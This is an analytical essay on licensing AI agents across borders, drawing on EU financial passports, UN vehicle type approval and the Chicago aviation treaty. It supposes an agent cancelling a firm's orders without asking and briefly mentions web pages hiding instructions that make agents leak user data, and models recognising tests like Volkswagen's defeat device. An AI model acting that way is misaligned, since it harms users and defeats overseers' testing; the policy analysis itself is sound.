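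Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, within days of Iceland's other two large banks. It had about 300,000 Icesave customers in Britain and 125,000 in the Netherlands, together more than Iceland's population. Iceland's deposit guarantee fund held only a tiny fraction of what it owed them. Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under an anti-terrorism law, and the British and Dutch governments paid the savers and asked Iceland to reimburse them. Icelandic voters rejected repayment deals in referendums in 2010 and 2011. In January 2013, the EFTA Court, which hears such cases for Iceland, ruled that Iceland had not broken EU deposit rules. The rules required Iceland to set up a guarantee fund, but not to use state money when a general banking crisis emptied it. The bank's remaining assets covered the savers' claims, but the last payment came only in 2016.

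This went wrong because Iceland was supervising a bank whose failure would hurt mostly foreigners, and because it could not have afforded to rescue them. Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, had collected British savings through a British subsidiary, which needed a British licence and belonged to the British guarantee scheme. When the subsidiary failed, its savers did not depend on Iceland's fund.

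The EU has since fixed part of the system. Each national fund must now guarantee €100,000 per customer and hold money in advance, normally 0.8% of the deposits it covers. If a bank fails, the home state's fund must first supply the money, and the host state's fund then pays local customers on its behalf. The funds are still national. The European Commission proposed a common one in 2015, but ten years later the member states had still not agreed to it.

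### Brokers and the choice of a lenient home state

Icesave's customers suffered because its home state was weak, but Landsbanki had not chosen Iceland for that reason. Other firms do choose their home state. In the 2010s, many online brokers took licences in Cyprus and used them to sell contracts for difference across Europe. These are bets on the price of a share or currency, usually made with borrowed money. ESMA reported in 2018 that, in national studies, 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money on them.

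Host states complained for years before anything changed. In August 2018, ESMA restricted the sale of these contracts throughout the EU, using a power to restrict a product regardless of the seller's home state. In June 2020, the FCA ordered several Cypriot brokers to stop selling the contracts in Britain, citing practices such as fake celebrity endorsements. By then many customers had lost money. In 2022, after reviewing how six national regulators supervised firms that sell abroad, ESMA issued a formal recommendation to the Cypriot regulator.

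Cyprus had ordinary reasons to welcome the brokers. A home state gets the fees, jobs and taxes from each firm it licenses, while most of the customers who may lose money live elsewhere. Malta, for example, has about 0.1% of the EU's population, so if a Maltese-licensed firm's customers were spread evenly across the EU, more than 99% of them would live in other countries. Shipping has a similar problem with flags of convenience.

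### The dispute over crypto licences

The same argument arose over MiCA within months. Malta licensed several large crypto companies very quickly, and other regulators suspected that it had not examined them properly. ESMA reviewed one of the licences and reported in July 2025 that Malta's authority had enough staff and expertise but had only partly met expectations, because it granted the licence while material issues were unresolved.

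In September 2025, the French, Austrian and Italian regulators jointly called for tighter rules and for ESMA to supervise the largest companies directly. The head of the French regulator said that France might refuse to honour passports from other member states, though she admitted that this would be legally difficult and bad for the single market. Malta's authority opposed central supervision, arguing that it would add bureaucracy and make Europe less competitive.

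On 4 December 2025, the Commission proposed to transfer the supervision of crypto companies from national authorities to ESMA, according to the law firm Arendt's *Market Integration Package*. The proposal covered companies of every size. CoinGeek reports that the European Central Bank supports the transfer, and CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026) reports that the bank restated its support for ESMA supervision on 18 November 2026.

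The member states want a smaller change. In May 2026, a broad majority wanted ESMA to supervise only significant crypto companies, according to a paper from the Council of the EU, where their governments meet. The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reports that finance ministers agreed on 9 October that only the most significant cross-border companies should move to ESMA immediately. On 7 December, the European Parliament's economic committee also voted, by 38 to 8, to give ESMA supervision of the significant companies, Asset Servicing Times' *ECON votes to adopt MISP* reports. The vote included a mandate to negotiate with the Council, and Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text. Until that text becomes law, Malta continues to supervise the companies it licenses.

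Both versions would leave small companies with their national supervisors, at least at first. This may be reasonable for crypto, where a small company usually holds little of its customers' money. It would be riskier for agents, because a start-up with ten employees can run an agent that deals with thousands of strangers a day.

### What an agent passport would need

An agent passport would have to improve on the financial one in several ways.

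Passporting for AI agents would require a licensed company with an office, capital and a responsible director in the home state. The deployer is the obvious candidate because it decides which tools the agent can use and when the agent must ask for approval. But the many-hands problem remains, because *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that neither the developer nor the deployer has both knowledge and control. Financial regulation offers a partial answer. A bank remains responsible for work it outsources, and the EU has some oversight of the technology suppliers on which many banks depend. The UK's Treasury is expected to bring major AI providers under similar rules by the end of 2026.

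The licence would also have to list permitted activities. This is fairly easy in finance, where taking deposits is a recognisable business. But a general-purpose agent that can use a web browser can do almost anything, so the list would have to restrict its actions directly. *How to Count AIs* suggests how this could work for an A-corp. The register would record, for example, that an agent may commit the company to at most $10,000, in one market but not another, until a certain date. The agent would sign each transaction with a digital key, and the other party's software would check the signature and the limits against the register in well under a second. Transactions outside the limits would fail. *How to Count AIs* proposes requiring businesses to make these checks by law, because the limits only work if the other party checks them.

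Host states would need the power to suspend an agent quickly. Under MiCA, a host state must first go to the home authority and wait to see whether its measures work. This may take weeks, and an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times in an hour. A better rule would let the host state immediately suspend the agent on its territory for a few days, while the home authority or a central body decides whether to extend the suspension. Misuse would have to carry a penalty, or host states would use suspensions to protect local companies.

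A licensed company may also be unable to pay for the harm its agent causes. Suppose an agent makes the same €40,000 mistake with 500 firms. The losses total €20 million, but a company with only €150,000, MiCA's highest minimum capital, could fully compensate just three of the firms. A guarantee fund could cover the rest up to a limit per victim. It would have to protect strangers whom the agent harms, whereas deposit guarantees protect only a bank's own customers. It would also have to be large and shared between countries, because many agents share the same few models and a fault in one model could make many deployers fail together, much as Iceland's banks did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that agents built on similar models may behave alike and that dependence on a few providers creates a single point of failure.

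A shared fund makes lenient licensing more tempting, however, because other countries would pay for most of the damage. The home state's fund should therefore pay a first share of every loss, large enough to discourage lenient licensing, before the shared fund pays anything. A central body would also need the power to inspect national authorities and take over supervision of individual operators. It should probably choose those operators by how many people and firms their agents deal with, not by revenue or staff.

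Passporting requires states to trust each other a lot. Inside the EU, a common legislature writes the rules and a common court can enforce them. *How to Count AIs* looks to looser arrangements, such as the Basel Accords on bank capital, but those set standards without giving any bank a right to operate abroad. Politics may also limit passporting, because a host state investigating harm would have to ask the home state who is behind an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that countries with a strong rule of law must refuse such requests from countries without it, unless the requesting country offers equivalent due process. It predicts that the agent economy will split along that line.

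### The German firm under a passport

Suppose the EU had such a system when the Portuguese owner's agent cancelled the German firm's orders. The deployer, an American company, could not get a passport directly, so it would have set up a subsidiary in Ireland and applied for a licence there. The licence might let the agent answer customers and place small orders, but require the owner's approval before it cancels anything.

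Under MiCA's procedure, the company would have notified only the countries where it sold the agent, so it would have notified Portugal but not Germany. Financial passports work this way because the people a bank can harm are mostly its own customers. An agent can harm people in countries where it was never sold, so the company would have to notify every participating state from the start.

The cancellation would breach the licence even if nobody had been negligent. The German authority could suspend the agent's dealings with German firms that day, provided the agent could tell which firms were German, and Ireland could order changes or withdraw the licence. A passport does not determine who owes compensation, so a court would probably still apply German law. But the firm could claim its €40,000 from the German guarantee fund, which would be much better for a loss of this size than suing in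 Delaware. The German fund would then recover the money from Ireland's fund, leaving Ireland to pursue the company.

The system would fail if the Delaware company sold the agent online without ever applying for a licence. The EU would then have to act on the people it can reach, for instance by forbidding Portuguese businesses to use unlicensed agents or by stopping payments to the company. India would also be outside the system, so Ireland could require licensed deployers to use only tool servers whose owners promise by contract to delete data on request. If the Indian server's owner broke that promise, the deployer would probably have to enforce it in an Indian court.

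## The view that states should share technical rules and accept each other's approvals, as with vehicles

Under a passport, host states have to trust the home state's supervision for as long as the company operates. Type approval requires less trust because it covers a product rather than a company. One state's authority tests the design against agreed technical rules, and every other state that applies the rules accepts its certificate. Makers of cars and car parts have sold across borders this way for more than sixty years.

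### The case for testing once

The most obvious benefit is avoiding repeated tests, since a headlamp that passes in the Netherlands does not need to be tested again in Japan. OICA, the international association of car makers, says in *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015) that the arrangement is meant to make trade easier. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated driving, argues in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that shared rules also spare developers the confusion and extra work that fragmented rules cause. Countries without the staff to test advanced AI would probably gain most, because they could rely on tests done by countries that have them.

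States would also give up fairly little, because type approval would add to territorial law without replacing it. A certificate covers how a product is built, while the law on using it stays national. France, for example, sets its own speed limits regardless of which country approved the car. Similarly, a shared rule could require agents to ask before spending money, while Germany kept its own law on contracts, consumer protection and compensation.

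Unlike passports, the system also does not need a common legislature or court. It works between the EU and Japan, for example, which share neither.

### How the 1958 Agreement works

The system is based on a 1958 UN treaty. The current text (United Nations, 2016) sets out how states make shared rules and what they owe each other afterwards.

A draft regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast in a committee of all the member states. The EU can cast one vote for each of its 27 members, which is enough to block any draft. If the committee approves a draft, the UN notifies every member state, and the regulation passes unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

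The regulation takes effect in every member state that has not objected or opted out. A state that stayed out can join later on 60 days' notice, and a state that joined can leave on a year's notice. A state that applies the regulation may keep its own rules, but it must accept a UN approval as an alternative to them, without requiring more tests, documents or markings.

A manufacturer seeks approval from the approval authority of a state that applies the regulation. The authority is responsible for the decision, but it can appoint technical services, often private testing companies, to do the tests and inspections. The manufacturer can usually choose where to apply, and it pays for the testing. This creates the same temptation to be lenient as the licensing of brokers in Cyprus does.

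Testing one car is useful only if the cars built after it are the same. Before it approves a design, the authority therefore checks that the factory can keep building to it. The authority also agrees a plan of regular checks with the manufacturer, which must keep the results for up to ten years. The treaty calls this conformity of production.

If a state finds that an approved vehicle does not match its approved design or comply with the regulation, it tells the authority that issued the approval. That authority must get the fault fixed. If the fault violates a technical requirement, the authority must withdraw the approval after three months, or six at most. Other states can meanwhile ban the sale and use of such a vehicle on their territory.

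This procedure doesn't seem to cover a vehicle that meets the regulation but is still dangerous. A worried state would have to either persuade four-fifths of the others to amend the regulation or give a year's notice and stop applying it.

### The diesel scandal and the 2018 reform

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected the laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars had the software, including some 8.5 million in Europe, all of which European authorities had approved.

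Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases on the road. The European authorities had missed it because they tested cars in the laboratory.

Mutual recognition then made it harder to deal with other suspect cars. In 2016, the German authority found that some Fiat models appeared to reduce their emission controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the standard test. Italy had approved those cars, so Germany had to complain to Italy, which insisted the cars met the rules. The European Commission tried to mediate and in May 2017 opened legal proceedings against Italy.

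States were revising the 1958 Agreement at the time. Session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle documents, show that Germany wanted stricter approval procedures because of "recent incidents of non-compliant vehicles and approvals". Germany had to follow the EU majority, which supported the draft without changes.

The EU kept mutual recognition but tightened its own law to stop depending on the approving authority alone. Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires national authorities to check cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. The Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. It also reviews the work of the national approval authorities. A separate reform added on-road emissions tests.

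### Countries that do not approve cars in advance

The United States, Canada and China never joined the 1958 Agreement. In the United States, car makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. The regulator tests some cars after they go on sale and can order recalls. (Emissions are different, since the EPA certifies those before sale.)

A second treaty, from 1998, lets these countries write global technical regulations with the EU and Japan, but it does not require any party to accept another's approvals. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a global regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making. Countries can therefore add to it. GlobalAutoRegs records that China's national regulation on automated driving follows the global draft but has additional and more detailed provisions.

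On 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States announced that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. They gave no date or procedure, and the two systems still differed eight months later. When RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explained an approval it had issued in April 2026, it noted that cars need approval before they enter the EU market, whereas American makers certify their own cars.

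The promise is hard to keep because there is no official American safety certificate for Europe to recognise. The EU would have to accept manufacturers' own declarations that their cars meet American rules, which differ from European ones. European road safety groups objected to the plan partly because American rules protected pedestrians less. An agreement on AI agents would face the same problem, since American states do not approve agents either.

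### How type approval handles software

A car maker can now change a car's behaviour overnight, years after an authority tested the car. Three UN regulations have dealt with this since January 2021.

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to have a system for finding and managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including new kinds of attack that appear after the sale.

Regulation 156 covers updates. According to an EU law, an update to one system may affect others that an authority has already approved. The manufacturer must therefore work out which approved functions an update could change before releasing it. If the update changes none, the manufacturer records it and releases it. Otherwise, the manufacturer may first need an extension of the approval or a new one. The authority checks the manufacturer's process for making these decisions rather than every update.

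Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway and the driver can look away. It has strict numerical tests. If another car cuts in, for instance, the system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is just enough, and the 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. Any competent laboratory can run this test and should get the same answer, which makes it fairly easy for other countries to accept the result.

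### The regulation on automated driving

Such tests are much harder to write for a car that drives itself everywhere. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions, one under each treaty. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, describes the version under the 1958 Agreement, Regulation 185, as a draft and starts the six-month period for objections, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described the rules as expected to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

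Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They still have to test it in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. But according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its "safety case", and monitoring once the cars are on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

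This is probably the only practical approach, but it weakens the case for testing once, because two authorities can reasonably disagree about the same safety case, whereas two laboratories should agree on whether a car stopped in time. The drafters seem aware of the problem, as a working group's list of further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) includes a review of the provisions on mutual recognition and the thresholds for system updates. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029.

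### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

The most useful recent test of mutual recognition involves a less automated system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles many driving tasks while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. RDW approved it in April 2026 and described the approval as a "European type approval with provisional validity in the Netherlands" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

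The approval was provisional because existing rules did not fully cover the system. EVXL's *RDW Confirms Tesla FSD (Supervised) Is in Its Final Review Stage* (2026) reports that the review relied on UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, and on exemptions under Article 39 of the 2018 EU regulation. Article 39 allows a national authority to approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if it is at least as safe. The approval is valid only in that country until the member states vote on it, although other countries can accept it earlier.

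RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

The European Transport Safety Council's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objected that the system seemed to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that Tesla had given RDW its own safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. Gore-Langton's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026) reports that the Dutch minister refused to reopen the approval. RDW replied that it had checked how Tesla collected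 the statistics and had not relied on them alone, but that commercial confidentiality limited what it could publish.

RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about fatal crashes. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary driving over that distance would lead to only about 0.1 deaths on average.

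By late November, 12 of the 27 member states had accepted the system, including the Netherlands and Italy (Prior, 2026, *Tesla Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). France, Sweden and Germany objected that it could exceed speed limits, and Germany also thought its name was misleading. Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving and tightened its monitoring of drivers. On 3 November, RDW approved a change that let the car exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

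France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. The vote is due on 15 December, after a postponement and two meetings that ended without a vote. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) explains that approval requires at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, and that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. The 12 states together have less than 30% of the population. Even with France and Germany, they would fall slightly short.

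Supporters of type approval can point out that one authority did most of the testing and the other states obtained real improvements without repeating all of it. However, the process has taken eight months so far, and France decided in September to run its own tests. States accept each other's approvals almost automatically when a detailed rule already exists, but they want to check new technology themselves. Nearly everything about AI agents is new, so at first most approvals would probably go through an exception like Article 39.

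The argument about speed also shows that design rules and national law overlap. Each country sets its own speed limits, but the approved design determines whether the car can break them. The same problem arises with every law that applies to an agent's actions.

### What the "type" of an agent would be

In vehicle approval, the type is a design that the factory copies. For an AI agent, the type would have to be the whole system: the model, its standing instructions, the kinds of tools it can use, its spending limits and the actions for which it needs approval. Although a handful of models run most agents, the model alone would not be enough, because the same model can be harmless when it only drafts emails and dangerous when it controls a bank account. The type could not include particular tool servers, because many of them disappear within days.

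That would mean a very large number of types, so authorities would want to reuse some of the work. In a paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain raises a similar idea for cars, which is to approve an automated driving system as a separate unit that several car makers could install. This would avoid repeated assessments. Britain also warns that the requirements may be hard to split, that suppliers may withhold information, and that legal responsibility may become unclear. All three problems already exist between the developers and deployers of agents. Still, certifying the model and running a shorter test on each finished agent would probably take less work than assessing every agent from scratch.

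Suppose Ireland had approved the Delaware company's agent as a design that always asks the user before cancelling an order. When the agent cancelled the German firm's orders without asking, it would no longer have matched the approved design. Germany could complain to the Irish authority, which would have to get the fault fixed or withdraw the certificate.

Germany could also ban the sale and use of the agent on its territory, but this would not stop a user in Portugal, just as location filtering would not. A treaty on agents would need to let a state block an agent's dealings with people on its territory wherever the user is. The certificate would not cover the €40,000 either. For cars, compulsory insurance provides that cover, and the Green Card system extends it to foreign vehicles.

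### Which updates would need a new approval

The approach of Regulation 156 could transfer to agents fairly directly, at least for the software around the model. A workable division might look like this:

| Change to the agent | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A security fix that leaves its behaviour alone | The deployer records the change and releases it |
| A new tool of a kind that the certificate covers | The deployer runs a standard set of tests and keeps the results |
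| A higher spending limit, or permission to act without asking | The authority checks the change and extends the approval |
| A new or retrained model | The agent needs a new approval |

The last row is the difficult one because developers release new models every few months, while RDW took more than 18 months to test one driving system. If every new model needed a full approval, certified agents would always run on old models, which could be less safe.

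In an October 2026 paper, available on GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed that authorities approve a car manufacturer's system for managing AI, including how it collects data, tests models and controls changes. The manufacturer would then not need a new approval for each model update.

This is attractive for agents too, but it assumes that the manufacturer can tell what an update will change. Engineers can usually trace which functions depend on which code in conventional software, but they mostly can't do this with a large neural network, where training on one narrow task can alter behaviour on unrelated ones. Japan has raised related concerns about cars in which a single AI model does all the driving, because it is hard to see how the model makes decisions or to find the cause of an accident. Until developers can better predict the effects of retraining, a new model should at least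 have to repeat every test the old one passed, even if the authority reviews the results only afterwards.

### Why vehicles are easier to test

Agents are in one respect easier to test than cars, because a laboratory can run the same agent through thousands of simulated tasks in an afternoon without anyone getting hurt when it fails.

However, failure is harder to define for agents than for vehicles. A crash is a failure in every country, but cancelling an order may breach a contract in Germany and be proper under a different contract in Japan. Whether an agent has caused harm often depends on the law and on what the parties had agreed, and a test result doesn't show either.

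Agents also do a much wider range of things than cars, and people try to mislead them, which pedestrians rarely do to cars. A web page can contain hidden instructions that cause an agent to send its user's data to a stranger. Attackers constantly invent new tricks, so a thorough test may be out of date within months.

In the diesel scandal, Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test, but some AI models can recognise a test without anybody designing them to. Authorities would therefore also need to check agents in real use, as the EU now does with vehicle emissions. No country yet has an agreed test for agents that others could accept.

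A first shared regulation could still cover a few functions whose tests give fairly clear results. An authority can test whether an agent stops when told to, asks before an irreversible action, stays within its spending limit and keeps a record of what it did. The test for asking first covers the fault that cost the German firm €40,000, though passing these tests would not make an agent safe in general.

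## The view that a treaty should govern entry and minimum standards, as in civil aviation

Type approval shows whether a product meets a technical rule, but a state also has to decide whether to let the product in. For cars this is a minor question, because police can stop the driver at the border. An aircraft can cross a whole country without stopping, so governments needed a treaty on entry as well as on safety. Supporters of a similar treaty for AI agents think each state should keep the right to exclude foreign agents but normally admit those that meet agreed minimum standards.

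### Why aviation is an attractive precedent

Louis Blériot flew from France to England in 1909, before any general treaty on flight existed. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, confirmed each state's full control of its airspace and set terms on which foreign aircraft could routinely pass through, rather than opening the air to everyone, like the high seas, or closing it to foreigners. It now has 193 members, including Iran, Israel and the United States.

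A government gives up less control under this treaty than under the other models. A host state cannot refuse a crypto company with a MiCA passport, and a state that applies a UN vehicle regulation cannot demand extra tests. Under the Chicago Convention, by contrast, a foreign airline needs the host state's permission to run a regular service.

The treaty is also fairly easy to keep up to date. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose Council of elected member states can adopt or change a technical standard by a two-thirds vote. The change then takes effect unless a majority of all members object, and no parliament has to ratify it. A similar procedure would be valuable for AI, since developers might release several generations of models while states were still ratifying a treaty.

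### Which aircraft may enter

Article 1 recognises that each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. The articles that follow divide flights into three groups.

Article 5 of the Chicago Convention lets unscheduled flights, such as private and charter flights, cross a member state or stop there to refuel without prior permission, though the state can order them to land. Under Article 6, scheduled airline services need the state's permission, which states mostly grant through bilateral agreements. States are still negotiating these agreements. According to ICAO, 87 states and 606 delegates took part in a five-day negotiating event in the Dominican Republic in November 2025.

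Article 8 of the Chicago Convention is the closest existing rule to one on AI agents. An aircraft without a pilot may fly over another state only with that state's special authorisation, and it must follow the terms of that authorisation. States first agreed on a similar rule in 1929, long before such flights were common. ICAO applies Article 8 both to drones steered from the ground and to fully autonomous ones. A private plane can enter without asking permission only if it has a pilot on board.

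Under Article 9, a state may ban flights over certain areas for military reasons or public safety, and in an emergency it may immediately but temporarily close its entire airspace. An emergency closure must apply equally to the aircraft of all other states.

### Nationality, certificates and standards

Someone also has to be responsible for the aircraft. Under Articles 17 to 21, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and only one state can register it at a time. The aircraft must display its registration marks, and the state of registration must disclose the owner to any other member state. Each state sets its own conditions for registration.

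Article 33 requires members to recognise the certificates that the state of registration issues for an aircraft and its crew, if that state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. A Japanese inspector can therefore accept a Brazilian pilot's licence without testing the pilot again.

Under Article 37, ICAO sets standards on matters such as airworthiness, licences and air traffic control. A state that cannot or does not want to follow a standard may depart from it under Article 38, but it must notify ICAO, which informs the other members.

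A treaty on agents could require similar notices in a form that software can read. An agent about to email a supplier in Japan could then look up how Japanese rules differ from the common standard. This would make local law much easier for deployers to follow, although the agent would still have to work out that the supplier was in Japan.

### Overflight rights and airspace closures

The states at Chicago also signed the Transit Agreement, a treaty for those willing to go further. It gives scheduled airlines the right to fly across a member state without landing, and to land there for purposes other than picking up or dropping off passengers, mail or cargo. ICAO's *International Air Services Transit Agreement* lists 135 parties. Russia, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia are not among them, China takes part only for Hong Kong and Macao, and Canada left in 1988. Brazil joined only in 2022. Several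 of the largest countries have thus kept overflight open to bargaining. Most of them still allow it because, according to the International Trade Centre's *International Air Services Transit Agreement*, most bilateral agreements include the same two rights.

Even parties to the Transit Agreement close their airspace to each other. India and Pakistan have both belonged to it since the 1940s, but each has banned the other's aircraft since April 2025, when an attack in Kashmir killed 26 people. Zulqernain (2026), in *18 months on, Pak extends airspace ban on Indian aircraft*, reports that Pakistan has extended its ban to 24 December 2026 and that some of Air India's long-haul flights take up to three hours longer. Both bans single out one nationality, which Article 9 of the Chicago Convention does not allow. Article 89 frees states from the convention's limits during a war or a declared national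 emergency, but the fighting between the two countries in May 2025 lasted only four days.

Wars also close airspace to everyone. During the Iran war in early 2026, KPMG (2026) listed the airspace of Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar as closed. Indian airlines had few alternative routes because Pakistan's airspace was already shut to them. Reuters' *Iran war deals double blow to Indian airlines* (2026) reports that over ten days Air India and IndiGo did not operate 64% of their 1,230 flights to the Middle East, Europe and North America.

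A state can complain to ICAO's Council, but the process is slow. Qatar complained after Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017. The International Court of Justice did not confirm that the Council could hear the case until July 2020, and the states settled the dispute before any ruling on the closures.

Even under a treaty, companies that sell agents could lose access to a country because of a political dispute. Pakistan could shut out an Indian company's agents however safe they were, just as Swiss stock exchanges lost their access to the EU. The treaty would mainly make entry predictable in ordinary times, when most business happens.

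### How states check each other

Recognising another state's certificates makes sense only if that state inspects its airlines properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how ICAO audits each state's oversight system, including its laws, its licensing and how it resolves safety problems, and publishes the results. If an audit suggests that a state cannot properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern", but it does not license airlines or ground aircraft.

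The pressure to improve comes from other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) independently assesses whether a foreign authority meets ICAO standards and places the country in one of two categories. Airlines from a country in the lower category cannot add routes to the United States. Mexico was in that category from May 2021 to September 2023, so American airlines could expand between the two countries while Mexican ones could not.

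The EU publishes a list of banned airlines. If an authority outside the EU cannot meet its international duties, the European Commission can put all of that country's airlines on the list. After the June 2026 update, the list banned 154 airlines, 126 of them because of inadequate oversight in 16 countries, according to the Commission's press release (Kurzy.cz, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*). Most of the bans therefore depend on a judgement about a state, and a well-run airline in one of those countries has to wait for its government to improve oversight.

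That can take a long time. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped the country resolve a significant safety concern. The EU still kept Kyrgyz airlines on its list until June 2026, when it removed them in recognition of 20 years of progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). The EU evidently considers ICAO's findings but does not treat them as sufficient.

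### The Boeing 737 MAX

Other states already watch weak aviation authorities, so a mistake by the most trusted authority is the harder problem. Regulators elsewhere largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flawed flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and other authorities relied heavily on its work. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing did not explain it in the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying, and other authorities followed its lead. On 10 March 2019,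 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

This time other authorities acted before the FAA. China grounded the MAX on 11 March. On the same day, the FAA told foreign authorities that the aircraft was airworthy, and on 12 March it said it had found no basis for a grounding. By the end of that day, the EU, Britain, Australia and Singapore had stopped MAX flights. Canada joined them on 13 March, and the United States followed within hours.

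Authorities also made separate decisions about when the aircraft could return:

| Authority | Stopped flights | Allowed them again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021, though passenger flights resumed only in January 2023 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, refused to leave the review of Boeing's redesigned 737 MAX to the FAA and flew the aircraft itself. EASA and Canada both added a procedure for silencing a distracting false alarm, which the FAA had not required. China let the aircraft return to service later than the others, which may have had as much to do with its trade dispute with the United States as with safety.

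A review panel that included nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so authorities that relied on the FAA's certification were also relying partly on Boeing.

Defenders of a treaty can say that the system corrected itself, because other countries' authorities could overrule the FAA within three days without the United States agreeing to withdraw the certificate. Germany could not do the same with the Fiats that Italy had approved. However, the correction came only after a second crash, more than four months after the first. ICAO's audits did not prevent the second crash, because they examine whether a state's oversight system is sound, and the American one looked sound.

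The case also suggests that only some states can act independently. EASA and China could examine a redesigned airliner themselves, but most countries could not and had to choose whom to follow. With AI the gap would probably be wider, since few governments have staff who can test an advanced model.

### A proposal to certify states

Trager and colleagues make the most detailed AI proposal on this model. They want states to set up an International AI Organization, which would certify states and leave inspecting companies to national regulators. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the agreed minimum standards into its law and show that it can enforce them.

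Those standards could require three kinds of licence:

- one for training and releasing any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ calculations to train;
- one for companies that do training on a large scale;
- one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

These licences mainly concern developers and the firms that host their models. In the running example, the Californian developer would need one, but the Delaware company that turned its model into an agent might not. Trager and colleagues accept that systems built on top of a model can change its capabilities and therefore need regulation too. A version for agents would need a fourth licence, for deployers.

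The organisation would have no power to punish anyone. Member states would instead ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to those states.

### Why states might join

The trade bans are the main incentive, because an uncertified state would lose customers in every member state. Trager and colleagues cite research that found international treaties are much more likely to achieve their aims if they include trade measures.

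They also suggest making application of the bans a condition of certification. A state that punishes another for breaking an agreement normally loses money and goodwill, so each state is tempted to leave this to others. Under the proposal, a member that failed to apply the bans would lose its own certificate and then face bans itself. Members would therefore enforce the bans by default and would have to cooperate with each other to avoid doing so.

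Countries with leading AI companies would keep foreign inspectors away from those companies' secrets, because their own regulators would do the inspecting. Countries without the staff to inspect AI companies could ask the international body to do it, which would make joining cheaper.

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think the system could begin with a few major countries and grow as the trade bans drew others in. It might not need a treaty. The full proposal mentions one possible model, the organisation that manages internet domain names, which was set up as a private non-profit.

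### Objections to certifying states

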